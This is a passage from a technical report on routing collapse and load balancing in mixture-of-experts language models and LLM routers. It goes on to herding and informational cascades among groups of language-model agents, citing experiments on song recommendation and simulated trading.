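Experts can also stop working while the load looks normal. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) lists these "dead experts" among three main sources of instability in its developers' training. The router keeps sending tokens to a dead expert, but the expert's output shrinks towards zero. One cause is a shared expert, which processes every token and can outweigh the others if their outputs are not scaled to match. The paper also describes the opposite problem, in which the outputs of one or two experts in a layer grow explosively while the training loss hardly changes.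 The developers therefore recommend monitoring each expert's outputs and parameters as well as its load. Their training run of more than 17 trillion tokens had a single loss spike.

Many loss spikes in MoE models have little to do with competition between experts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes spikes in a preliminary run of an 80-billion-parameter model. Two changes to the routing didn't fix the problem, but a penalty on very large outputs from the MoE layers did. *InfiX-V1* (2026) traces most of its spikes to rounding errors and extreme values. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) warns that a wide spike can itself upset the balance between experts, and that the imbalance then tends to get worse. Its own run, on a model of about 300 billion parameters, had no wide spikes and no routing disruption.

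When the loss spikes, the Chinese company DeepSeek deliberately uses out-of-date routing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the company rolls training back a short way and then, for a certain period, chooses experts using the parameters from some steps earlier. Training is about 20% slower in this mode, but DeepSeek uses it so rarely that the overall slowdown is negligible. Old information caused the trouble in Huberman and Hogg's model, but here the delay probably helps because a bad update can't change the routes immediately.

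None of these reports gives the share of runs that collapse, and companies mostly publish reports on models that turned out well, so the real rate could be much higher than they suggest. Collapse forced Arcee to start again after its first few runs, but in *Mixture of Wide Experts* it only wasted capacity. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports only one loss spike in a large run, and *Every FLOP Counts* reports a large run where any spikes were narrow and the routing stayed balanced. Teams that watch for collapse can apparently often avoid it. Still, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that routing can become unstable at large scale, particularly late in training, when a failed run has already used most of its budget.

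### Reinforcement learning and shifting routes

After a language model has learned from text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the tokens of good answers more likely. Because the model changes between writing an answer and learning from it, many methods weight each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. A token whose probability rose from 0.40 to 0.50 gets a weight of 1.25.

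In an ordinary network, a small change in the parameters usually changes this ratio only a little. In an MoE model, it can replace one expert with another, and the token's probability may jump. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) points out that the routes can differ even if the parameters are the same, because one program usually writes the answers and another does the training. Rounding is enough to cause this. *InfiX-V1* notes that a coarse number format can make two close scores look equal and so change which experts the router picks.

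One remedy, routing replay, records which experts were chosen and reuses those choices in training. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) compares a form of replay with the simpler approach of freezing the router's parameters. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the run with the frozen router crashed at around step 120, after reaching an average of 62.5% on four mathematics tests. The run with replay completed all 180 steps and reached 70.7%. The paper concludes that the damage spreads through the whole model and that the router alone can't be the cause. Freezing the router also doesn't keep the routes constant, because the layers before it keep changing its input.

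Replay doesn't always work, though. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tried two variants and found both insufficient. *PR2* (2026) notes that recorded routes go out of date as the router learns, so it tries to predict how the router will change.

Engineers sometimes use the term "routing collapse" for several different failures. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, lists three causes: routes that flip between updates, two programs that route the same token differently, and a router that settles on a few experts. Only the last involves a few experts taking nearly all the work. The other two can make a model fail even when its load is perfectly even, and they resemble accounting errors more than competition because no expert gains anything from having been chosen before.

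### Routers that choose between whole models

Some services use a router to send easy questions to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models, where each model is a complete language model. These routers can also settle on a single model. According to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), Lai and Ye (2026) found that routers which predict a quality score for each model choose the most expensive one more often as the budget grows, even for questions that a cheaper model could answer. They found this on two benchmarks and in several existing routers.

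Lai and Ye call this routing collapse too, but it does not require the loop inside an MoE layer, because the models have finished training and don't improve by answering questions. A simpler explanation is that when cost doesn't matter, the router picks whichever model has the higher predicted score, even if it predicts 0.91 for the expensive model and 0.90 for the cheap one. Errors in the training data can have a similar effect, and *Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes collapse to noisy training labels.

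Routers can also collapse onto the cheapest model. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) tested routers on questions for which the smallest model was the right choice 79% of the time. The routers learned to pick it almost every time, regardless of which question features they were given. The loss in accuracy on those questions was modest, with 78.7% answered correctly compared with 86.6% under perfect routing. On a medical exam, however, accuracy was 39.2% when about 83% was possible.

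Partial collapse is common in current LLM routers, including commercial ones. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) reports that they often send most questions from one source to the same model, regardless of how hard each question is. It also finds that two or three models are usually enough to get close to the best accuracy that routing by difficulty can achieve, so a router with many models may lose very little accuracy by leaving most of them unused.

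Routers that learn while in use can have their own feedback loop, because they get feedback only on the model they chose. In *RouterWorld* (2026), several of these routers ended up sending everything to one model. With three models available, they favoured the largest, which was both the most accurate and the most cost-efficient, since it finished tasks in fewer steps. The collapse was therefore a sensible response to the rewards. But if a weaker model had taken an early lead, a router that never tried the others would have had no evidence that they were better.

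## How are experts kept balanced, and does that make a router a market?

Developers almost always include a way to stop an MoE model's router from concentrating on a few experts. They can penalise uneven loads during training, cap the number of tokens per expert, let the experts select the tokens, or adjust the scores of busy experts. A penalty that grows with an expert's load resembles a congestion charge on a busy road, and an adjustable score resembles a price.

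### A penalty on uneven load

The most common method adds an auxiliary loss, which is a penalty for uneven load, to the prediction error that training reduces. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, define it as

auxiliary loss = α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are four experts and that f and P are equal for each of them. Leaving α aside, the penalty grows as follows:

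| Loads | N × Σ fᵢPᵢ |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 × 0.52 = 2.08 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 × 1 = 4 |

Multiplying by N keeps the value for an even load at 1 however many experts there are.

Training can't adjust f directly, because f is a count that changes in jumps, but it can adjust P. The penalty rises by αNfᵢ per unit increase in Pᵢ. With α = 0.01 and the loads in the second row, the increase is 0.028 for the busy expert and 0.004 for each of the others. The penalty therefore pushes probability away from the experts with the most tokens, which works against the collapse loop.

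Choosing α is difficult. Fedus and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and found that 0.01 balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main task. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, found that a weak penalty let the router collapse and a strong one made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The changes that even out the load may differ from those that improve prediction.

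Li adds that the penalty keeps every expert in training and spreads work across chips, and that these two purposes don't always need the same amount of balance. If a chip holds several experts, their loads can differ without slowing anything down, as long as each chip's total load is similar.

### Capacity limits and dropped tokens

A capacity limit caps the number of tokens each expert can process in a batch. Fedus and colleagues set this limit by dividing the tokens evenly among the experts and multiplying by a capacity factor. With 1,000 tokens, four experts and a factor of 2, each expert has 500 slots. If the loads are 700, 100, 100 and 100, the busiest expert is 200 tokens over its limit. Those 200 tokens skip the layer and come out unchanged.

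In this example, 200 tokens go unprocessed while 1,200 slots at the other three experts stay empty. This differs from hoarding, despite the resemblance, because the designer reserved those slots in advance and no expert's reserve grows when slots run short.

With an auxiliary loss, Fedus and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1% of tokens dropped. Lowering the capacity factor from 2 to 1 raised training speed from 860 to 1,000 examples a second, while the prediction error after 100,000 steps rose only from 1.554 to 1.561. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that a factor of 2, which is common, leaves at least half the capacity unused and still doesn't prevent every overflow.

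Newer software can process however many tokens arrive at each expert, so no token has to skip the layer. This "dropless" routing protects quality, but a busy expert takes longer, and the other chips have to wait for it.

### Letting experts select tokens

In expert-choice routing, experts select tokens instead of tokens selecting experts. With 1,000 tokens and four experts, each expert takes the 250 tokens that score highest for it, so the load is exactly even. But according to *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023), several experts often select the same token while other tokens get no expert at all. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) counts the varying number of experts per token as an advantage, because tokens differ in how much processing they need.

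Expert choice has a more serious problem in models that write text. Such a model has to predict each token from the ones before it, but whether an expert takes token 10 depends partly on the scores of later tokens. Token 10's route therefore contains information about text the model is supposed to predict. Wang and colleagues calculated that in a model with nine MoE layers and 16 experts, two per token on average, the routes could carry more than 50 bits per token, while 15 bits are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of about 32,000.

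They also trained a model with 2 billion parameters to look for the leak. When the experts selected from groups of 512 tokens instead of 8,192, the loss fell by about 10%, which is abnormally large. Shuffling the tokens before grouping them, which made the leaked information harder to use, removed most of that gain. The gain would be useless in practice because later tokens don't exist yet when a model is writing.

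*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) replaces the ranking with a cutoff. An expert processes a token if the token's score is above a running average of earlier cutoffs, so the decision doesn't depend on later tokens, but the load is even only on average.

*Self-Routing* (2026) compares some of these methods in a small model with eight experts. The model's validation loss, the prediction error on text kept out of training, was 2.842 without balancing, 2.821 with an auxiliary loss and 2.818 with expert choice. Results on other tests were mixed, and leaked information may explain part of expert choice's score. Balancing helped a little here, but the differences are too small to show which method is better.

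### Adjusting the scores

Wang and colleagues, several of them at DeepSeek, proposed leaving the loss alone and adding a bias to each expert's score. After every batch, the bias changes by a fixed step u:

new bᵢ = bᵢ + u × sign(average load − load of expert i)

The sign is +1 for an expert with too few tokens and −1 for one with too many. Suppose a busy expert scores 0.62 for a token and a quiet one scores 0.60. With u = 0.001, the gap shrinks by 0.002 per batch, and after 11 batches the token goes to the quiet expert. The bias affects only which experts are selected. The weight on an expert's output still comes from its original score, and gradient descent doesn't adjust the bias.

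This method, known as loss-free balancing, also has a problem with old information. Its biases depend on the previous batch, because using the load of the current text would leak information about later tokens, as expert choice does. At u = 0.0001 the biases adapted too slowly, and at 0.01 they fluctuated late in training and made the load less even. Wang and colleagues chose 0.001.

Even with a good step size, the biases may not settle. Sirovatka and colleagues point out that a bias that always moves by the same amount must keep overshooting its ideal value, and they suspect that this destabilises training. For Trinity Large, they limited the steps smoothly and added momentum, which averages out recent changes. The simpler remedy in *Beam Model Technical Report* is to lower the step from 0.001 towards zero after an initial period.

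Experiments disagree about whether biases are better than a penalty. Han and Zhong (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, trained 216 models with 1 billion parameters to compare each method at its best settings. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, used loss-free balancing as a baseline for their own method. Perplexity in the table below is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

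| Experiment | Measure | Auxiliary loss | Loss-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | Perplexity (lower is better) | 9.56 | 9.50 |
| Wang and colleagues, 3 billion | Perplexity (lower is better) | 7.97 | 7.92 |
| Han and Zhong, 1 billion | Validation loss (lower is better) | 3.690 | 3.654 |
| Teng and colleagues, 746 million | Average of seven tests (higher is better) | 0.540 | 0.508 |
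| Teng and colleagues, 10.3 billion | Average of seven tests (higher is better) | 0.663 | 0.643 |

Teng and colleagues suggest that their small batches may have hurt loss-free balancing in the smaller model. A gap remained in the bigger model despite a larger batch, but they used a step of 0.01 there, and Wang and colleagues had seen fluctuations at that step size.

The evidence on balance is also mixed. In Wang and colleagues' smaller model, the busiest expert had 72% more than the average load with the penalty and 4% more with biases (a MaxVio of 0.72 and 0.04). Han and Zhong found the load slightly more even with the penalty, probably because the best setting in their search was a penalty a thousand times stronger than the one Wang and colleagues used.

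Developers often combine biases with an auxiliary loss. *Slicing and Dicing* reports that biases alone give worse models than an auxiliary loss, and that biases with a weaker auxiliary loss do better. *DeepSeek-V4* describes combining biases with a slight penalty that prevents extreme imbalance within a single text. In its first few layers, the model assigns experts by a fixed formula based on the token's identity. An early lead can't grow in those layers, because what the experts learn doesn't change the routes.

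### Even loads and uneven skill

An expert can get its full share of tokens and still handle them badly. Teng and colleagues therefore leave the routing rule alone and change how much each error counts in training. Their method tracks the errors on each expert's tokens and gives more weight to the experts with the highest errors. In the 10.3-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score from 0.663 to 0.677.

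In a test on a smaller model, forcing it to use experts from the middle of the router's ranking instead of the top raised the loss from 3.19 to 7.25 with ordinary training and from 3.18 to 7.07 with the new method. The increase was 4.3% smaller with the new method, but both versions became very bad at predicting text. A router that sends tokens to poorly suited experts to equalise the load could therefore make predictions much worse. The test was much harsher than ordinary balancing, though, which mostly changes the choice between experts that the router rates almost equally.

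Experts became more specialised. An expert's advantage on its preferred subject grew by 30%, and the statistical link between experts and subjects became 13% stronger. The new method still worked better with the auxiliary loss (0.552) than without it (0.545). Teng and colleagues didn't test ordinary training without the auxiliary loss, so we can't tell how much that loss contributes on its own.

Even loads may be the wrong goal when developers adapt a finished model to a narrow task. He and colleagues argue that an auxiliary loss then adds corrections that compete with the task. They use biases to make the loads less even, pushing less relevant experts towards inactivity, and keep a couple of experts active for every token to preserve knowledge from the others. Their models did more than 2.5% better on average than those from earlier methods, though this result doesn't show how much of the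 gain came from the biases and how much from the always-active experts.

### Overload in a finished model

A model whose experts were well balanced in training can still overload a chip when people use it. Users send a different mix of text than the model saw in training, and a burst of similar requests can go disproportionately to the same experts. *GEM* (2026) reports significant imbalance during use even in models trained with bias updates.

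A server processes many requests together, and each layer finishes only when its slowest chip does. If time is proportional to load and the busiest chip has R times the average load, the chips work for an average of 1/R of the time the layer takes. At R = 2, half of the computing capacity is idle.

*PROBE* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured R for two large models running on eight chips. While the models were reading prompts, R repeatedly rose above 2.6, even with about 32,000 tokens in a batch. While they were writing answers, R ranged from 1.43 to 2.28, and about half the computing capacity sat idle. In *ISER-MoE* (2026), the four busiest experts in a layer of 384 handled 13% of the assignments, compared with 1% under an even load.

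Engineers can move a busy expert onto a chip with quiet ones, or copy it onto another chip so that the copies share its tokens. Zhu and colleagues built a system that predicts with about 90% accuracy which experts the next layer will need, and copies the busy ones in advance. This lowered the average R from 2.13 to 1.09. The system processed prompts up to 1.32 times as fast as a fixed placement did, and generated answers up to 26% faster than a system that places experts according to past loads.

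The same waiting happens in training. *TopoEP* (2026) used copying to cut the time the slowest chips spent on expert computation by 49% to 64%. *MegaFlux* (2026) reports average speedups of 1.45 times for computing the model's outputs and 1.28 times for computing the corrections.

Copying doesn't always pay:

- **Layers that are already balanced.** *CRAFT* (2026) found that copying is effective in layers where the busiest expert has more than ten times the average load. It does little in layers where the highest load is close to the average.
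- **Small batches.** *MegaFlux* slowed some small, uneven workloads to 0.91 times their original speed, because managing the copies took longer than the waiting it prevented.
- **Slow transfers.** According to *ISER-MoE*, copying four experts takes between 330 and 898 microseconds. The system has to hide that time behind other work, or the copying itself causes a delay.

Old information causes trouble here too. Zhu and colleagues gave the system that relies on past loads a stream of programming tasks, then switched suddenly to Chinese text at around step 200. The system became faster after about 110 steps, once it had collected enough data, but its performance fell sharply after the switch because the copies were in the wrong places for the new load. Unlike the agents in Huberman and Hogg's model, the tokens didn't react to the crowding, so there was no swing back and forth.

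This is an overload, not a flash crash. A slow chip doesn't attract more tokens, so the delay doesn't make itself worse, and it ends when the mix of requests changes or the system moves the experts. Someone could in principle cause such an overload on purpose, and spare copies of experts and limits on each user's requests would help against that too.

### Where the prices are

A congestion charge makes a busy road more expensive, so some drivers take another one. The auxiliary loss similarly penalizes probability on expert i at a rate of αNfᵢ. But a driver pays the congestion charge and decides whether the trip is worth it. Tokens and experts don't bear the penalty or make any such decision, and it only changes the parameters the router uses to calculate its scores.

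The biases are closer to real prices, at least mathematically. Han and Zhong start from an allocation problem in which each token needs K experts, each expert must receive the same number of tokens, and the total score should be as high as possible. A standard solution method assigns a number to each expert's limit and adjusts it until demand matches capacity. Loss-free balancing makes one such adjustment per batch. A negative bias works as a price that rises when an expert receives too many tokens. An earlier method, BASE layers, ran a shortened auction for every batch, which Han and Zhong consider too slow for large models.

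They prove that, if the scores stay fixed and the steps are small enough, every expert's load ends up within N − 1 tokens of the target and stays there. Their experiments used 64 experts and a target of about 24,600 tokens per expert, so the bound would be 63 tokens, or 0.3% of the target. Real scores change throughout training, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply there. Still, nothing in the theory suggests that the price mechanism itself would cause a crash. The fluctuations that Wang and colleagues saw at a step of 0.01 seem more like the result of adjusting too much after each batch.

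### Do trained routers play a congestion game?

If balancing works like a charge, a trained router might behave as though each token avoided crowded experts. Mouzouni (2026), in *Congestion or Temperature?*, tests this idea with a congestion game, a model in which players choose among resources that get worse as more players use them. The players are tokens and the resources are experts. A token that uses expert i has the cost

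−qᵢ + γμᵢ

Here qᵢ is the expert's quality, μᵢ is its share of the load, and γ, the congestion coefficient, measures how much crowding matters. The choices also have some randomness, set by λ, which works like a temperature. In equilibrium, where no token would gain by choosing differently, the loads satisfy

μᵢ = exp((qᵢ − γμᵢ)/λ) / Σ exp((qⱼ − γμⱼ)/λ)

Mouzouni proves that there is always exactly one such equilibrium. To see what it looks like near an even load, write μᵢ = (1 + εᵢ)/N, so that εᵢ is the expert's relative departure from an equal share. Taking logarithms gives

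λ log(1 + εᵢ) + γ(1 + εᵢ)/N = qᵢ − c

where c is the same for every expert. For small εᵢ, log(1 + εᵢ) is almost equal to εᵢ, so

(λ + γ/N) εᵢ ≈ qᵢ − c′

with another constant c′. Only the sum λ + γ/N affects the loads. With 64 experts, λ = 1 and γ = 16 give a sum of 1.25, and so do λ = 1.25 and γ = 0. In both cases, an expert whose quality is 0.1 above the average gets about 8% more than an equal share. Tokens that avoid crowds and tokens that simply choose more randomly produce nearly the same loads.

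Mouzouni fitted the game to 14 saved versions of OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with 64 experts in each of 16 layers, from early training to its release. He used the router's average score for each expert as the measure of that expert's quality. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported that γ rose from 14 to between 36 and 39 during training and later fell from 27 to 9. That would have suggested that routing steered away from crowded experts more strongly at first and less strongly later.

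The November 2026 revision withdraws it. The original method divided all the scores by their average absolute value. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change any route, but it changed the estimate of γ. For one saved version, adding 0, 0.5 and 1 gave estimates of 31.5, 76.0 and 46.8. In simulated data with no congestion, the method gave a γ of up to 11.5.

The new analysis fits temperature and congestion together, measuring error as the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual load shares. The best value of the congestion term was zero in 223 of 224 cases (16 layers in each of 14 versions), and no positive value improved the fit by more than 0.002. The effective temperature did change, falling from 0.95 to 0.90 early in training and rising to 1.08 by the end.

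The congestion effect in OLMoE's routers is *not identified*, which means that these data can't single out its value. When Mouzouni raised the fitted congestion term from 0 to 10 and adjusted the temperature to compensate, the error changed by at most 0.031, less than the 0.096 difference between two samples of text from the same model. These loads would therefore look much the same with a strong congestion effect as with none, so the result doesn't show that the routers lack one.

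If training had taught the router to avoid crowded experts, the average scores that Mouzouni used to measure quality would already reflect this. The fit could then find no additional congestion even though balancing had shaped the scores. Mouzouni suggests that data on single tokens or batches might separate quality from congestion. The study also covers only one model and 673 tokens of text.

In ordinary top-k routing without capacity limits, a finished model chooses experts for a token from that token's own scores and any biases left over from training. The number of other tokens at an expert doesn't affect the choice, so routing can't be a congestion game while the model is in use. The charge and the prices work only during training, when developers apply them to one router that serves one goal. That is closer to a planner who uses prices to divide up work than to a market of separate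 traders. After training, the prices are fixed and can't respond to a burst of similar requests, so engineers have to copy or move the experts instead.

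## Do groups of language model agents follow the herd?

Unlike tokens in an MoE layer, agents in a swarm can often see what others have done before they act, so they can herd in the strict sense. Economists showed in 1992 how a herd can form even if everyone in it reasons correctly. Experiments with language models have given conflicting results. In one, most agents followed the crowd far more than people did, but in another they almost ignored it.

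### How sensible choices produce a herd

Suppose agents choose between A and B, one after another. One option is better, and at the start A and B are equally likely to be the better one. Each agent has a private signal, a piece of evidence only it can see, that points to the better option 70% of the time. Each agent also sees what earlier agents chose, but not their signals.

1. The first agent follows its signal, because it has no other evidence.
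2. The second agent makes the same choice if its signal agrees. If its signal disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out. Assume that it settles such a tie by following its own signal.
3. Suppose the first two agents both chose A. The third can work out that both had signals for A. Even if its own signal favours B, the evidence is two to one for A. One of the A signals cancels the B signal, and the one left over makes A the better option with a probability of 70%. The third agent therefore chooses A.
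4. The fourth agent knows that the third would have chosen A with either signal, so the third choice adds no evidence. The fourth agent also chooses A whatever its signal, and so does everyone after it.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, call this an informational cascade. In their basic model it never ends, even if it is wrong. The first two signals are both right with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the other 42% of cases the first two choices cancel out, and the third agent starts afresh. The share of cascades that settle on the worse option is therefore

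0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58 = 15.5%

The share of wrong cascades depends on how agents break ties. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, also lets tied agents follow their own signals, because this rule minimizes herding. Bikhchandani and colleagues have them toss a coin, so the second agent sometimes copies the first against its own signal, and the share of wrong cascades rises to 24.7%.

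An agent that used only its own signal would be wrong 30% of the time, so joining the herd still improves most agents' accuracy. But herding leaves evidence unused. A majority vote among 11 agents that couldn't see one another would be wrong about 8% of the time, and a vote among 101 would almost never be wrong.

In Banerjee's example, 100 diners choose between two restaurants, and restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine diners have signals favoring B, but the one with a signal favoring A chooses first. The second diner's signal cancels the first, so she relies on the 51% odds and picks A, and everyone else follows. If the second diner had followed her own signal, the third would have learned something from her choice, and the rest would have gone to B. Banerjee concludes that a group can do better if its first few members can't see each other's choices.

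Cascades are also fragile because even one that a thousand agents have joined is based on only about two signals, so a little new public evidence can overturn it. If agents could see earlier signals as well as earlier choices, a long enough run of contrary evidence would change everyone's behaviour. This matters for AI systems because their designers can decide whether agents pass on their evidence or only their conclusions.

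### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published Music Lab, an experiment in which people could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers split the participants into nine separate "worlds". In eight of them, people saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, and in the ninth they saw no counts. The counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, because a song that happened to get an early lead attracted more downloads.

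Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with language model agents and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It looked at the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Every recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn. For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 worlds:

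- **Independent.** One world of 1,440 agents, which saw the titles in random order without counts.
- **Weak influence.** Eight worlds of 720 agents, which saw the counts beside titles in random order.
- **Strong influence.** Eight worlds of 720 agents, which saw the counts and a list with the most recommended songs at the top.

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. The independent world shows what each model's agents like when they can't see one another. To measure how far another world departs from it, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

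D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is song i's share of the recommendations in the world with counts, and qᵢ is its share in the independent world. D is zero if each song has the same share in both worlds. If two songs split the recommendations evenly in the independent world but 90% to 10% in the world with counts, D is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37.

Agents from every model chose differently when they saw counts than when they chose independently. On average, they diverged about nine times as much as people did under weak influence and about four times as much under strong influence. The ratio fell because moving popular songs to the top of the list changed people's choices even more than the agents'. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much.

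The same songs didn't win in every world. Under strong influence, a song's share of recommendations differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds with the same model. That is more than the average song's entire share, which is 1/48, or 2.1%. Between two random halves of the independent world, the average difference was only 0.3 points.

To see how much the early agents mattered, Hashemi and colleagues compared the song shares among all later agents with the shares among the first 30. They also compared each world's overall shares with those in the independent world. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation:

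| Population | Match with independent choices, weak | Match with first 30, weak | Match with independent choices, strong | Match with first 30, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Average of 8 other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.998 |

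Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer. Agents of one model share tastes and would agree to some extent without seeing any counts, so a high match with the first 30 doesn't prove herding by itself. The gap between the two correlations is stronger evidence of herding. In Gemma 3 4B's strong-influence worlds, later agents reproduced the early ranking almost perfectly, even though that ranking was only weakly related to what the model's agents chose independently.

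Models that scored higher on a general intelligence index herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. The models also differ in size and training, so these correlations don't show that greater capability reduces herding. All 13 are weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may therefore herd less.

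### Why some cascades correct themselves

A song that leads by luck can lose its lead if enough people judge for themselves. To check for this, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent ranking. Among people, the later half matched the independent ranking better in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the agents, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

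A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that an agent copies with probability h, choosing songs in proportion to their current shares, and otherwise follows its own taste. Let s be a song's current share and q its share without copying. The next agent then picks the song with probability hs + (1 − h)q, which differs from s by (1 − h)(q − s). The share always drifts back towards q, but each new choice changes a running total less than the one before. After the number of agents grows from m to n, the expected gap is

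(n/m)^−(1−h)

times what it was. Between agent 30 and agent 720, it shrinks to about 20% of its size if h is 0.5, but only to 73% if h is 0.9. In a world of 720 agents, heavy copying could therefore look like a permanent error even if it would eventually correct itself. Hashemi and colleagues accordingly don't rule out correction in longer runs. If agents favour the leading song by more than its share, however, the lead can sustain itself, much as a favoured expert's lead does in Kiselev's router model.

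### What the song experiment leaves open

The comparison with people is rough. People listened to music by real bands and decided whether to download it, while the agents read lyrics and decided whether to recommend them. Nobody has run the lyrics task with people, so the change in task may explain some of the difference between people and agents. People were also much more likely than most models to pick songs near the top of a list, whatever the songs were. Some of their response to the sorted list may therefore have been due to position. If so, the strong-influence comparison understates how much more the agents herd.

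The comparison between agents that see counts and agents that don't is much cleaner, because only the information about other agents changes. The songs, personas and model are the same in both groups, so common-cause correlation can't explain the difference. By the test for inheritance, the causal loop is present. Hiding the counts cuts the loop, and the agents return to their independent choices.

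It may still have been reasonable for agents to follow the counts when choosing which lyrics to read. They had only titles to judge by, so they ignored very little evidence of their own when they picked popular songs. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, so the limit on reading explains part of the effect but not all of it. Making the models' output less random didn't reduce the herding.

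The task also had no correct answer. If a world settles on an odd set of songs, the set differs from what its agents would have chosen independently, but it isn't wrong in the way a diagnosis can be. Each population used a single model, so the result may not apply to a team that mixes several.

### Traders who ignored the crowd

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) found much less herding. Hansen and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. They replaced the professionals with four language models. Eight traders act in turn. Each receives a white or blue signal about the asset's value, which is right 70% of the time, and sees the current price and all earlier trades. Before each trade, every trader states what they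 would do with either signal, which shows the experimenters whether the signal affects the decision. A trader is herding if most earlier trades were purchases and they would buy with either signal.

The price changes what a sensible trader should do. After two purchases that reflect good signals, the chance that the asset is worth 100 is 0.49/0.58, so a price that takes in this evidence rises from 50 to 84.5. A third trader with a bad signal values the asset at 70, by the same two-to-one reasoning as before. At 84.5 she should sell, as her signal suggests. If the price had stayed at 50, she should have bought with the herd. Hansen and Lee tested three rules for the price:

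| Price | AI followed its signal | Professionals followed theirs | Herding was the best choice for AI | AI herded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in every trade fully | 61% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Moves too slowly | 97% | 51% | 37% | 0% |
| Stays at 50 | 99.7% | Not tested | 38% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of decisions, and the AI figures are averages over four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. In most of the remaining decisions, the models followed one of the two signals and did not trade on the other. When the price adjusted to reflect every trade, the models traded against the crowd 9% of the time, which is never the best choice in this game.

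The models avoided herding largely because they ignored the other traders' evidence. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a bad signal meant a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, so it valued the asset at 30 and decided to sell. If it had also considered the earlier trades, it would have valued the asset at 83. About 63% of the models' explanations used only the signal. Hansen and Lee consider this independence good for financial stability, but it meant ignoring useful information.

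Hansen and Lee also tried to make the models trade for the highest profit. Their abstract describes this as explicit guidance towards profit-maximising decisions, but they actually told the models in each round whether it was best to follow the herd. With the slow price, the models then herded in 47% of decisions, although herding was the best choice in 82%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 herded 75% of the time, and Nova Pro never did. When the prompt only told the models to act as a professional trader who maximises profits, they behaved much as they had without the guidance. Most of these models therefore herd when told to, but the result provides little evidence that a profit motive alone would make them do it.

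Some of the agents' independence also depended on wording. With the slow price, agents followed the signal in 99% of decisions when green meant good news and red meant bad news, but in only 51% when the colours were swapped. With the colours swapped, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards and Llama 3 sometimes bought regardless of the signal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved about the same with either colour scheme.

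In *AI and Financial Stability*, a discussion of the study, Liu suggests that the models may have learned in training not to herd, perhaps from finance professionals who help produce training data. Liu also asks what would count as private information for an AI trader, since nearly everything it can read is public. Traders who all follow the same news aren't herding, but they can still end up acting alike.

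### Which experiment is closer to an AI system?

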